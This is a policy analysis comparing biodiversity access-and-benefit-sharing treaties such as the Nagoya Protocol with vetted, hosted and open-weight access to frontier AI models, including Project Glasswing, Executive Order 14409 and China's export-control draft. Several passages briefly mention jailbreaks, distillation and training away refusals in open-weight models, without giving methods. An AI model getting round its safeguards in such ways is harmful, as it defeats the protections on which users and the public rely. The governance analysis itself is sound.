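# Access and benefit sharing regimes as templates for controlled access to frontier AI models

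## What is access and benefit sharing, and why compare it with AI?

Access and benefit sharing (ABS) is a rule that users of a resource get it under agreed conditions and return part of the gain to the provider or to a common fund. Governments wrote it into a global treaty in 1992 for genetic resources, which are plants, animals, microbes and other living material whose genes have actual or possible value. They later adapted it to crop seeds and influenza viruses. Similar questions now arise about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many countries want these models, but only a few companies hold them, and an owner who publishes one cannot take it back.

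### From free collection to sovereign rights

Botanists and naturalists from the global North long collected plants and animals in the South without asking local communities or governments. In *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines*, Eccleston-Turner and Rourke (2021) describe a double standard in which collectors treated the living material as a public good, open to all, but the medicines and other products derived from it as private property. According to the Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva, whom they quote, the North wanted to keep its free access to the developing world's genetic diversity, while the South wanted the North's proprietary plant varieties declared public too.

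Before the 1980s, genetic resources counted as the common heritage of humankind, available without restriction, according to Dialogue Earth's *A deal on the benefits of genetic resources is key*. This doctrine favoured the collectors, because countries rich in species often lacked the technology to exploit them and so gained much less from open access.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 United Nations treaty, changed the legal position by recognising each state's sovereign rights over the biological resources within its borders. It came into force on 29 December 1993, and the law firm review Covington's *Resolving access and benefit sharing from biodiversity* (2025) lists 196 parties. Its first article, reproduced in Imperial College London's *What is the Nagoya Protocol?*, commits the parties to conserve biodiversity, use it without depleting it, and fairly share the benefits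 from genetic resources. It names the transfer of relevant technologies as one way to share those benefits.

Access and benefit sharing was meant to support conservation as well as fairness. People usually earn more in the short run from exploiting a habitat than from keeping it, and economists would call the resulting loss of species a market failure. If the users of genetic resources paid for them, the state would have money for conservation and a reason to spend it there. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke call this a compromise of the kind favoured at the time, a market solution that traded sovereign rights for money or other benefits.

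In the resulting transaction, a provider supplies the resource and a user does research or makes products with it. Suppose a drug company wants to screen soil bacteria from another country for new antibiotics. It first needs prior informed consent, which is the provider country's permission before anyone takes or uses the resource. It then needs mutually agreed terms, the contract that sets the conditions of use and the benefits owed. That contract might limit the research to antibiotics, forbid the company from passing the bacteria on, and give the provider a royalty on any drug. A royalty is a monetary benefit. Non-monetary benefits include training, technology, data, joint research, and the products themselves, such as a share of a manufacturer's vaccines.

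A case from 2012 shows what can happen when provider and user have no common understanding of these steps. A physician in Saudi Arabia sent a sample from a patient with a severe respiratory infection to Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands. The cause turned out to be a new coronavirus, now known as MERS. As Eccleston-Turner and Rourke recount, Erasmus applied for a patent that covered, in part, the virus's genetic sequence, and supplied the virus to other researchers under its own transfer agreement. The Saudi government objected that this violated its sovereign rights, but Erasmus kept sharing the virus. Whether or not the Saudi claim was valid, the government had lost practical control of the virus when the sample left the country.

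Under the 1992 Convention, one provider and one user negotiate each deal by default. They can fit the terms to the resource, but a user who works with material from ten countries may have to deal with ten authorities and ten sets of laws. Covington notes that only a handful of countries had adopted rules on benefit sharing by the mid-2000s. Governments negotiated the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 to fix this. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026) count 142 parties to the protocol as of July 2026.

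The alternative is a standard material transfer agreement (SMTA), a fixed contract that governments negotiate once and every recipient of a sample accepts. It avoids separate negotiations and gives a small provider country the same terms as a large one. But the legal scholars Morten Walløe Tvedt and Tomme Young argue that when governments agree on a model contract, they bind the provider countries in advance but not the companies and institutes that will use the material. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke apply this criticism to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2011 after Indonesia had withheld bird flu viruses. Under the Framework, countries hand over viruses on fixed terms, while vaccine makers negotiate theirs with the WHO.

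### Forms of access to an AI model

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model, but sharing the weights is only one way to give access to it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three decisions: which parts of the model to share (weights, code, training data, outputs), what people may do with each part, and which people may do it. The permitted uses range from sampling (collecting outputs) through inspection to fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). Each of the familiar labels for AI releases refers to a combination of these decisions.

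An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, with or without licence conditions. Users can run it in private, study how it works, adapt it to a language the developer neglected, or train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The owner can prevent very little of this. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the owner cannot see what happens on other people's machines or recall the files. Kembery and colleagues stress that one bad decision to publish, made anywhere, therefore creates a risk everywhere for as long as copies exist.

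With hosted access, the owner keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, while users send requests and receive answers over a network. The owner can keep records, block some requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Researchers also call this arrangement "structured access". *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes a definition that compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can use the model but don't get enough information to build a modified version.

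The keycard comparison somewhat overstates the owner's control. Users can phrase requests to get past the filters, and they can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Hosted access also has drawbacks for honest users. They cannot inspect the weights, they can fine-tune only if the owner offers it, and the owner can raise the price or cut off their access. Kembery and colleagues note, for example, that limits on fine-tuning might most affect people whose languages the model handles badly. They also warn that too much restriction could hold back safety research and leave decisions about the technology to very few people.

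Vetted access is hosted access for users whom the model's owner, or a government, has checked and approved. It lets the owner offer abilities that would be too dangerous for the general public. For example, a hospital's security team could use a model to search the hospital's own software for flaws. The owner knows who each user is and can hold them to a contract. The difficulty is then choosing whom to approve, which has already become a diplomatic matter. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models in June 2026, while China was offering free AI to the developing world.

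### The case for the comparison

Viruses are the closest biological match for frontier models. A sample of a new influenza strain helps a vaccine maker but could also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Similarly, a model that can assist with drug design or find software flaws can be used for good or harm. Crop seeds are much less dangerous, but the treaty covering them has the most fully standardised contract. In both biology and AI, the holder could give the resource to everyone or refuse everyone. A contract offers a middle option, giving access to those who accept limits on use and give something back.

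Ownership is also uneven in both fields. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) named the United States and China as the main countries with frontier developers. In September 2026, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* still found that no middle power could match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) adds that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

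Open release alone does not solve this, because free download rewards those who have computing power and engineers, much as free collection of genetic resources rewarded those who had laboratories. Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, writes in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that an AI system can carry an open-source licence and remain out of reach for most people because they lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise it needs. An agreement that includes training and computing power could therefore do more for a poor country than a public link to the weights, provided that someone pays for the training and computing power.

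The parallel is awkward, however, because the richer party holds the frontier models. Under the 1992 Convention, the poorer party often holds a resource that the richer party wants, which gives the poorer party something to bargain with. A country that asks for access to a frontier model has to offer something else, and existing AI proposals differ over what that might be.

### Who has drawn it

The direct comparison with the Nagoya Protocol appears in a footnote. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches four institutions, including a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. Users in member countries could query the model on the partnership's central servers, or the partnership could send the weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country,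 which would fine-tune the model and host access to it there. Belfield compares the second option to shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to monitor the licensees for copying the model or fine-tuning it in ways that gave it dangerous abilities.

The footnote discusses everyone outside the partnership, using the Global South as its example. Belfield first argues on moral grounds that everyone should share in the benefits of such a powerful technology, partly because everyone bears some of its risk. Many international agreements, however, "look more like 'deals'". On this view, the Nagoya Protocol, or the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety under the same convention, can be seen as an exchange in which the Global South supplies genetic resources or biosafety and receives a share of the benefits. Belfield then suggests that genetic resources "may be analogous to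 the 'data commons' used for pre-training", the shared data on which developers train models, and cites *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), which proposed a public data trust for training data. Belfield also draws a parallel between biosafety failures in the Global South, which threaten rich countries, and AI misuse there, which might threaten them too. Belfield leaves to further research what bargaining power the South has and what such deals would look like.

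In this version, the training data corresponds to the genetic resource, and the model to the drug that a company makes from it. People who contributed data are the providers, and AI companies are users who owe them something. One can also treat the model itself as the resource, which makes the company the provider and a ministry or laboratory abroad the user. The choice reverses who owes whom, and Belfield's few lines do not settle which version to use.

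Other writers have proposed bargains over AI access, but mostly model them on regimes other than access and benefit sharing. Belfield's main text repeatedly uses the phrase "access and benefit-sharing", but its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and polices nuclear technology. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain, and cites nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had earlier suggested an international body to acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them, with membership as a reward for countries that accept rules on responsible use. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, described in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a coalition of states would share benefits to make up for the burdens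 of safety regulation.

In these schemes, a country receives access and in exchange regulates AI at home or helps to keep dangerous systems from spreading, whereas ABS contracts mainly require the recipient to share the gains. Dennis and colleagues allow for either arrangement. They count computing power, access to models and a share of the profits as benefits to share, and they note that access could depend on compliance with safety protocols. They also warn that a powerful state could use this condition to coerce a weaker one. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and non-proliferation.

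The comparison between access and benefit sharing and access to AI models is largely undeveloped. The nearest counterpart to an SMTA is Tiedrich and Avdulla's suggestion, in *How can standard contract terms advance responsible AI data and model sharing*, that standard terms could make it easier to share data and models responsibly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the World Trade Organization and the international aviation and shipping bodies as precedents for dealing with the unequal distribution of computing power, data and algorithms. It omits the biological regimes, which one might expect it to include. Bot Populi's *Large Looting Models* makes a separate argument that is easy to confuse with this comparison. It accuses developers who train models on biological data of mass biopiracy, but it is concerned with AI companies as users of genetic resources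 and offers no scheme for access to the models.

Developing the comparison with AI carries a risk, because governments have already extended ABS once beyond the problem it was made for, to viruses. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke think that was a mistake. In their view, it gives providers and users opposing incentives and turns access to medicine, a human right, into something a country must exchange samples for. They would pursue virus sharing and fair vaccine distribution as separate goals. A similar objection would apply to any AI scheme in which a clinic's access to a diagnostic model depended on whether its government had data or promises to offer in return.

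### Four tests

Whether an ABS regime is a good template for frontier models depends first on access. Users should get the resource in a usable form without years of negotiation, and holders should keep supplying it. The regime must also deliver benefits, meaning money, products or skills that have reached someone, not just been promised in a contract.

The third test is whether a regime limits risk. Biological regimes start at a disadvantage here because governments designed ABS for fairness and conservation and dealt with biosafety in a separate protocol. An ABS contract can therefore provide for royalties without doing anything to keep a dangerous virus out of the wrong laboratory.

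The fourth is whether the regime still works when the material can be copied. A provider who holds the only sample can insist on terms before handing it over, but genetic sequence data can replace the sample for some kinds of research. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke point out that the PIP Framework attaches no benefit-sharing duties to using such data. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to set up a separate mechanism for it, according to *Researchers caution that biodiversity benefit-sharing needs a radically new approach* (2023). Model weights are data from the start, and even a user who never receives them can copy some of the model's capabilities through distillation.

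## Who can use the strongest AI models today, and on what terms?

As of December 2026, the general public can use very capable hosted models from American companies, and anyone with enough computing power can run Chinese open-weight models that are some months behind. The most dangerous abilities are harder to get. A few companies decide who may use a model to look for software flaws without the usual filters, and since June 2026 the US government has taken part in some of those decisions.

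### Programmes run by the companies

Companies have held back new models since at least 2019, when OpenAI, worried about disinformation, released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with selected partners. The main worry now is hacking, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the restrictions of 2026 as a consolidation of that earlier practice.

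The most visible programme is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

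Anthropic chose the partners itself. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the scale of potential harm is a sensible way to ration a defensive tool, but it favours large suppliers. A health ministry in a country of five million would struggle to qualify, however badly it needed the help.

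The partners owed little in return. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, use the model for defence, and share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic covered much of the cost, with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received from it. In ABS terms, the provider subsidised the users and asked mainly for information, without requiring royalties or payments to a common fund.

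Some of the benefit reached outsiders. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers fixed it, which protects everyone who installs the update. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, so the number found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

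On 6 October Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into a level called Specialized Access. Security professionals can now apply for the level that suits their work. Approved users get Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with filters that block fewer requests. Two customers using the same model can therefore get different answers, depending on what Anthropic knows about them.

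OpenAI also runs vetted access for defenders, under the names Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber. RUSI reports that security researchers complain about the companies' schemes generally because they do not understand what type of access they have received or how much freedom they have to probe the model. Without knowing this, they can hardly judge whether the terms are fair.

### Executive Order 14409

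President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the same day that Anthropic widened Glasswing. The order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".
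2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

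The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous virus would apparently fall outside the definition. This gap matters when comparing the order with the rules on pathogens.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* accepted this when the order came out, concluding that the government had no veto and that participating developers would still control when they released a model to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

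Ten days after the signing, the administration used a different power.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model intended for general use. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. According to Axios, Amazon also shared a report saying its researchers had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat.

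In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that this was an "is-informed" letter, a directive to a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or transfer them to any foreign person. The firm called it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them.

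Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. RUSI attributes this to the difficulty of complying more narrowly. A company with hundreds of millions of customers presumably cannot check all their nationalities in one evening.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process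 that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and representatives of other AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian that month. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, and nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some trusted US organisations to use the models again. The same day, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch, but the government had asked for a limited one, and OpenAI had told the government who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release in July.

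The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos on 30 June. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to guardrails to limit abuse of Fable's cyber capabilities. The department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The affair lasted 18 days, but it still set an alarming precedent for foreign customers, who lost a commercial service overnight because of a dispute they had no part in.

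### Reactions abroad

Allied governments responded by asking for access. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told reporters that the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos through Glasswing and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

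In late June the EU and several European governments gave the United States something it wanted by joining Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Washington was restricting their access to frontier models at the time. An ABS contract would have tied their contribution to that access, but the Europeans joined and then had to ask for access separately.

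Other governments and companies looked for ways to depend less on American models. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the directive strengthened foreign ambitions for "AI sovereignty" (AI that a country controls itself), which damaged the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad. A group of British firms including BAE Systems announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring real independence, and expects countries in the Global South to rely more on open-weight models.

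### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so other developers had to rely on leaks for its contents.

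Those leaks suggest that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Open-weight models are exempt, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them.

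Outsiders also did not know who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond to several requests. Two months later, Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. The order contains no such ban, but it lets the developer and the US government choose the early partners.

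Conner had already argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the voluntary framework was voluntary in name only. The order disclaimed licensing on 2 June, the government took Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June, and OpenAI accepted a restricted launch on 26 June. In his view, these steps together create a licensing regime, though no single one does. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* similarly argues that if the government can issue one-off directives backed by criminal penalties, companies will treat its requests as orders.

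This argument seems right about the incentives, though it relies on an inference about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI described its restricted launch as a response to a request, and a company can have commercial reasons to stay close to the government. Conner accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to its doing so under secret criteria, without disclosure, judicial review or a role for Congress.

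The companies can also tighten access without a government order. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. During the pause, Anthropic's newest models may be available only to outsiders the company has vetted.

### Open-weight models as the alternative

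People can still download open-weight models without being vetted. The best ones come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. They are some months behind the strongest closed models. RUSI found that some had come close on tests of cyber skills, although closed models were still better at the hardest work of exploiting flaws.

For many countries that is good enough. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A government that runs its own copy of one of these models needs no approval from the US government or an American company, and a cut-off like the one in June would not affect it.

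The American framework does not restrict open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that curbs on the use of Chinese models are being negotiated separately. Nolan points out that, oddly, the exemption covers the models that concern Washington most. Smaller American developers of open models also worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

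### China's Announcement No. 48

Access to Chinese models depends on Chinese policy. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, MOFCOM, 2026) proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

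Across the three fields, the draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26. Xie and Huang (2026) give an AI example of each in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. China would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic limits access to much the same vulnerability-finding ability through its vetted programmes.

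China's proposed export controls would not apply to technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download around the time of the proposal. On a plain reading, the exemption would cover an open-weight model released this way. If a company has not yet published a controlled technology, releasing it as open source would count as an export but qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry described this as close to "report and export at once".

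Xie and Huang also asked about the different ways in which Chinese companies sell AI abroad. The ministry's spokesperson answered that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

| How the foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website, an online software service or an API (a connection for other programs) | Outside the export controls |
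| As a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the export controls |
| As an installation abroad | Inside the controls, licence needed |
| As an installation abroad in a lower-risk setting, such as the company's own overseas cloud | Inside the controls, but eligible for an automatic licence |

The Chinese draft roughly separates hosted use, which it leaves alone, from handing over the weights, with an exception for small versions on devices. It mainly regulates who holds the technology. The US Commerce Department's June letter, by contrast, stopped foreigners from even sending questions to a model on Anthropic's computers.

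The public could comment until 15 November, but one part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the ministry before they sell the technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of its owner to a foreign party. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The duty also covers deals already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Registration gives the government a record of who receives what, which the checkpoints in ABS regimes are also supposed to provide.

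### No right to access and no duty to share

None of these arrangements gives an outsider a claim to access. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. Anthropic has publicly answered part of this for Glasswing by describing how it chose who got access. The threshold for the American framework is classified. In Conner's deliberately partisan example, officials could, without telling anyone, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

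The EU's access has a firmer legal basis but a narrower purpose. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models in order to evaluate them, and the statute sets out when and how. This regulatory right to inspect does not entitle a European hospital or university to use the model for its own work.

Executive Order 14409 contains something like a promise of benefits. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The beneficiaries are all American. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear who will pay. Section 5(c) rules out any "right or benefit" enforceable in court against the United States.

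China's offer is wider but just as discretionary. The ministry's spokesperson promised support for AI capacity in the Global South, and easier exports for joint projects and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Easier licensing removes an obstacle for Chinese companies that already want to export, but it does not oblige them to supply a model, train anyone or give up part of their revenue.

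Anthropic has also admitted far fewer organisations than it thinks need access. By June it had selected about 200, but it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced cyber tools. In April it had suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run this work, but Anthropic itself still runs the expanded programme it launched in October.

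## What has the Nagoya Protocol delivered?

Provider countries have reported about $54 million in payments under their ABS laws since the Nagoya Protocol entered into force in 2014, which is very little for a treaty with 142 parties. More countries have received training, joint research and shared results than money, and many Indigenous peoples now have a legal right to be asked before outsiders use their resources or knowledge. The Protocol also set up a system for checking on users, but most countries barely use it.

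### The route of one sample

Take again the drug company that wants to screen another country's soil bacteria, and suppose that it is German. Under the treaty text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Nagoya Protocol* (2025), the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company looks up the provider country's rules in the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, an international website for national laws and permits. It then applies to the country's competent authority, which must decide in writing "within a reasonable period of time". The treaty sets no number of days.
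2. The authority grants or refuses consent. If an Indigenous or local community has an established right over the bacteria, its consent is needed too.
3. The two sides negotiate the mutually agreed terms. These can cover royalties, patents, who else may receive the bacteria, and what happens if academic research turns commercial.
4. The provider country issues a permit and posts it in the Clearing-House, where it becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate has a unique number and names the provider, the user and the material, unless these details are confidential.
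5. The company takes the bacteria to Germany and keeps the certificate on file.
6. During research or product development, the company reports to a checkpoint, a German authority that asks where the material came from and whether the company had permission. The checkpoint can pass the answers to the provider country through the Clearing-House, in a notice called a checkpoint communiqué.
7. If the company sells an antibiotic, it pays whatever the contract requires.

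The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) describes one Ethiopian agreement under which the user pays $50,000 up front, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and 3.5% of net profits. The user owes the first two amounts even if the research fails, but the royalty depends on a product that may take decades to arrive or never arrive at all.

National procedures vary widely. In Cameroon, consent lasts for one year, during which the applicant has to negotiate terms with whoever holds the resource. Palau requires fourteen elements in every contract, and in Malta the contract serves as the permit. Twenty-one countries told the Secretariat that they require no consent.

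### Whose law applies

The provider country's law determines who may take the bacteria, who must consent and what the contract must contain. That law has no force in a German laboratory, so Article 15 requires Germany to take measures against the use of foreign material obtained without the consent and terms that the provider country requires.

The Protocol requires the user country to check that a contract exists, but not to collect the royalties. If the company breaks the contract, the provider has to go to court or use another procedure named in the contract, such as arbitration.

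The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 511/2014* (2014), a compliance law, requires users to take due care to establish that they obtained their material lawfully and that the benefits are shared as agreed. They must obtain the certificate, keep it, and pass it on to the next recipient of the material. If no certificate exists, they need other evidence, such as the date and place of collection, the source, and any permit or contract. A user who still can't tell whether the material is lawful must get a permit and agree terms, or stop using it. Users must keep these records for 20 years after they stop using the material.

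EU authorities ask for a declaration when researchers receive funding and when a product reaches its final stage of development. A company that pays for its own research therefore declares nothing until a product is almost ready. National authorities also inspect users based on risk, and must give special consideration to concerns from provider countries. They can order a user to correct shortcomings, and each member state sets its own penalties.

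The Protocol's rules on use cover only research and development on the genetic or biochemical make-up of the material, so they don't apply to importing nuts to sell as food. Other cases are harder to classify, and the EU and its member states told the Secretariat that they still struggle to apply the definition.

### The $54 million

Van Vooren and Gevrenova reviewed the 103 national reports that governments uploaded in the first half of 2026, the first such reports since the Protocol took effect. Of the countries, 65 had ABS legislation, but only 22 reported any monetary benefits. The others reported zero or left the section blank. The reported benefits totalled about $50 million for genetic resources and $4 million for traditional knowledge, such as a community's knowledge of which plant eases joint pain.

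The 22 countries together reported receiving about $6.2 million a year, or $280,000 each, over an average reporting period of 8.5 years. India reported $35.1 million, almost two-thirds of the total. Costa Rica received $5.3 million, South Africa $4.6 million, Indonesia $2.4 million and Brazil $2.0 million, which leaves less than $5 million for the other 17. Brazil's figure covers about 25 years, so some of that money may be unrelated to the Protocol.

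The CBD Secretariat reached almost the same total, $53 million from 23 parties. The match suggests the arithmetic is sound, but both counts depend on what governments chose to report. Some governments gave different amounts in two official reports, and the Secretariat took the midpoint between the lowest and highest readings. Many governments have no system for tracking benefits, and others treat the amounts as confidential. South Africa left out payments that companies made directly to harvesters. By March 2026, 46 parties had not filed a report on the Protocol. The true total is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

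It is also unclear how much of the money has paid for conservation. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on its own administration between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of the money Brazil reported. They compare the global total with the $200 billion annual shortfall in biodiversity funding that governments reported in 2022.

Both authors work for Covington, which advises companies on ABS. Van Vooren also represents industry on the steering committee of a new international fund for payments linked to sequence data. Anyone can check their total against the national reports, but their explanation of why it is so low relies partly on their experience as the companies' lawyers.

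### Certificates and checkpoints

The Secretariat's figures show how far each part of the system has developed:

| | February 2018 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the Protocol | 105 | 142 |
| Parties with ABS laws, administrative rules or policies | 75 | 110 |
| Parties with at least one checkpoint | 29 | 65 |
| Parties that have published certificates | 12 | 34 |
| Certificates published | 146 | 6,269 |
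| Checkpoint communiqués published | 0 | 371 |

The figure of 110 parties counts even those with just policies or partial measures. Only 66 of them said they had everything they needed to implement the Protocol. Governments also reported issuing about 24,000 permits, roughly four times the number of published certificates, although some were export permits or did not qualify for other reasons.

Checkpoints are the weakest part of the Protocol. Almost all parties in the Western European group have one, but only about a third of African parties and a quarter of those in Asia and the Pacific do. Many do little in practice. Checkpoints in just 33 countries had collected or received any information from users, and all 371 published communiqués came from 15 parties.

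Enforcement has been light. Nineteen parties said they had dealt with breaches of their compliance rules. Germany fined users in two cases and let others produce the missing documents afterwards. It had to drop some proceedings because the provider country never replied when asked whether its own law applied. The United Kingdom sent 12 advisory letters. British officials also built an automated tool that screened 62,973 research projects for possible relevance to the Protocol, and they review the flagged projects by hand.

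The Secretariat describes the level of identified breaches as very low. This is weak evidence that most users comply, because few authorities may be looking for breaches. Fewer than a quarter of parties have a checkpoint that has gathered any information.

The Protocol's official review of 2026 was also cautious. A statement by the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB, 2026) reproduces its main findings. According to these findings, counting laws and offices does not establish whether any of them work, and the limited progress on checkpoints is "concerning". The review also found that weak monitoring tends to lead countries that fear misuse of their resources abroad to adopt more cautious access rules, which honest users must also follow.

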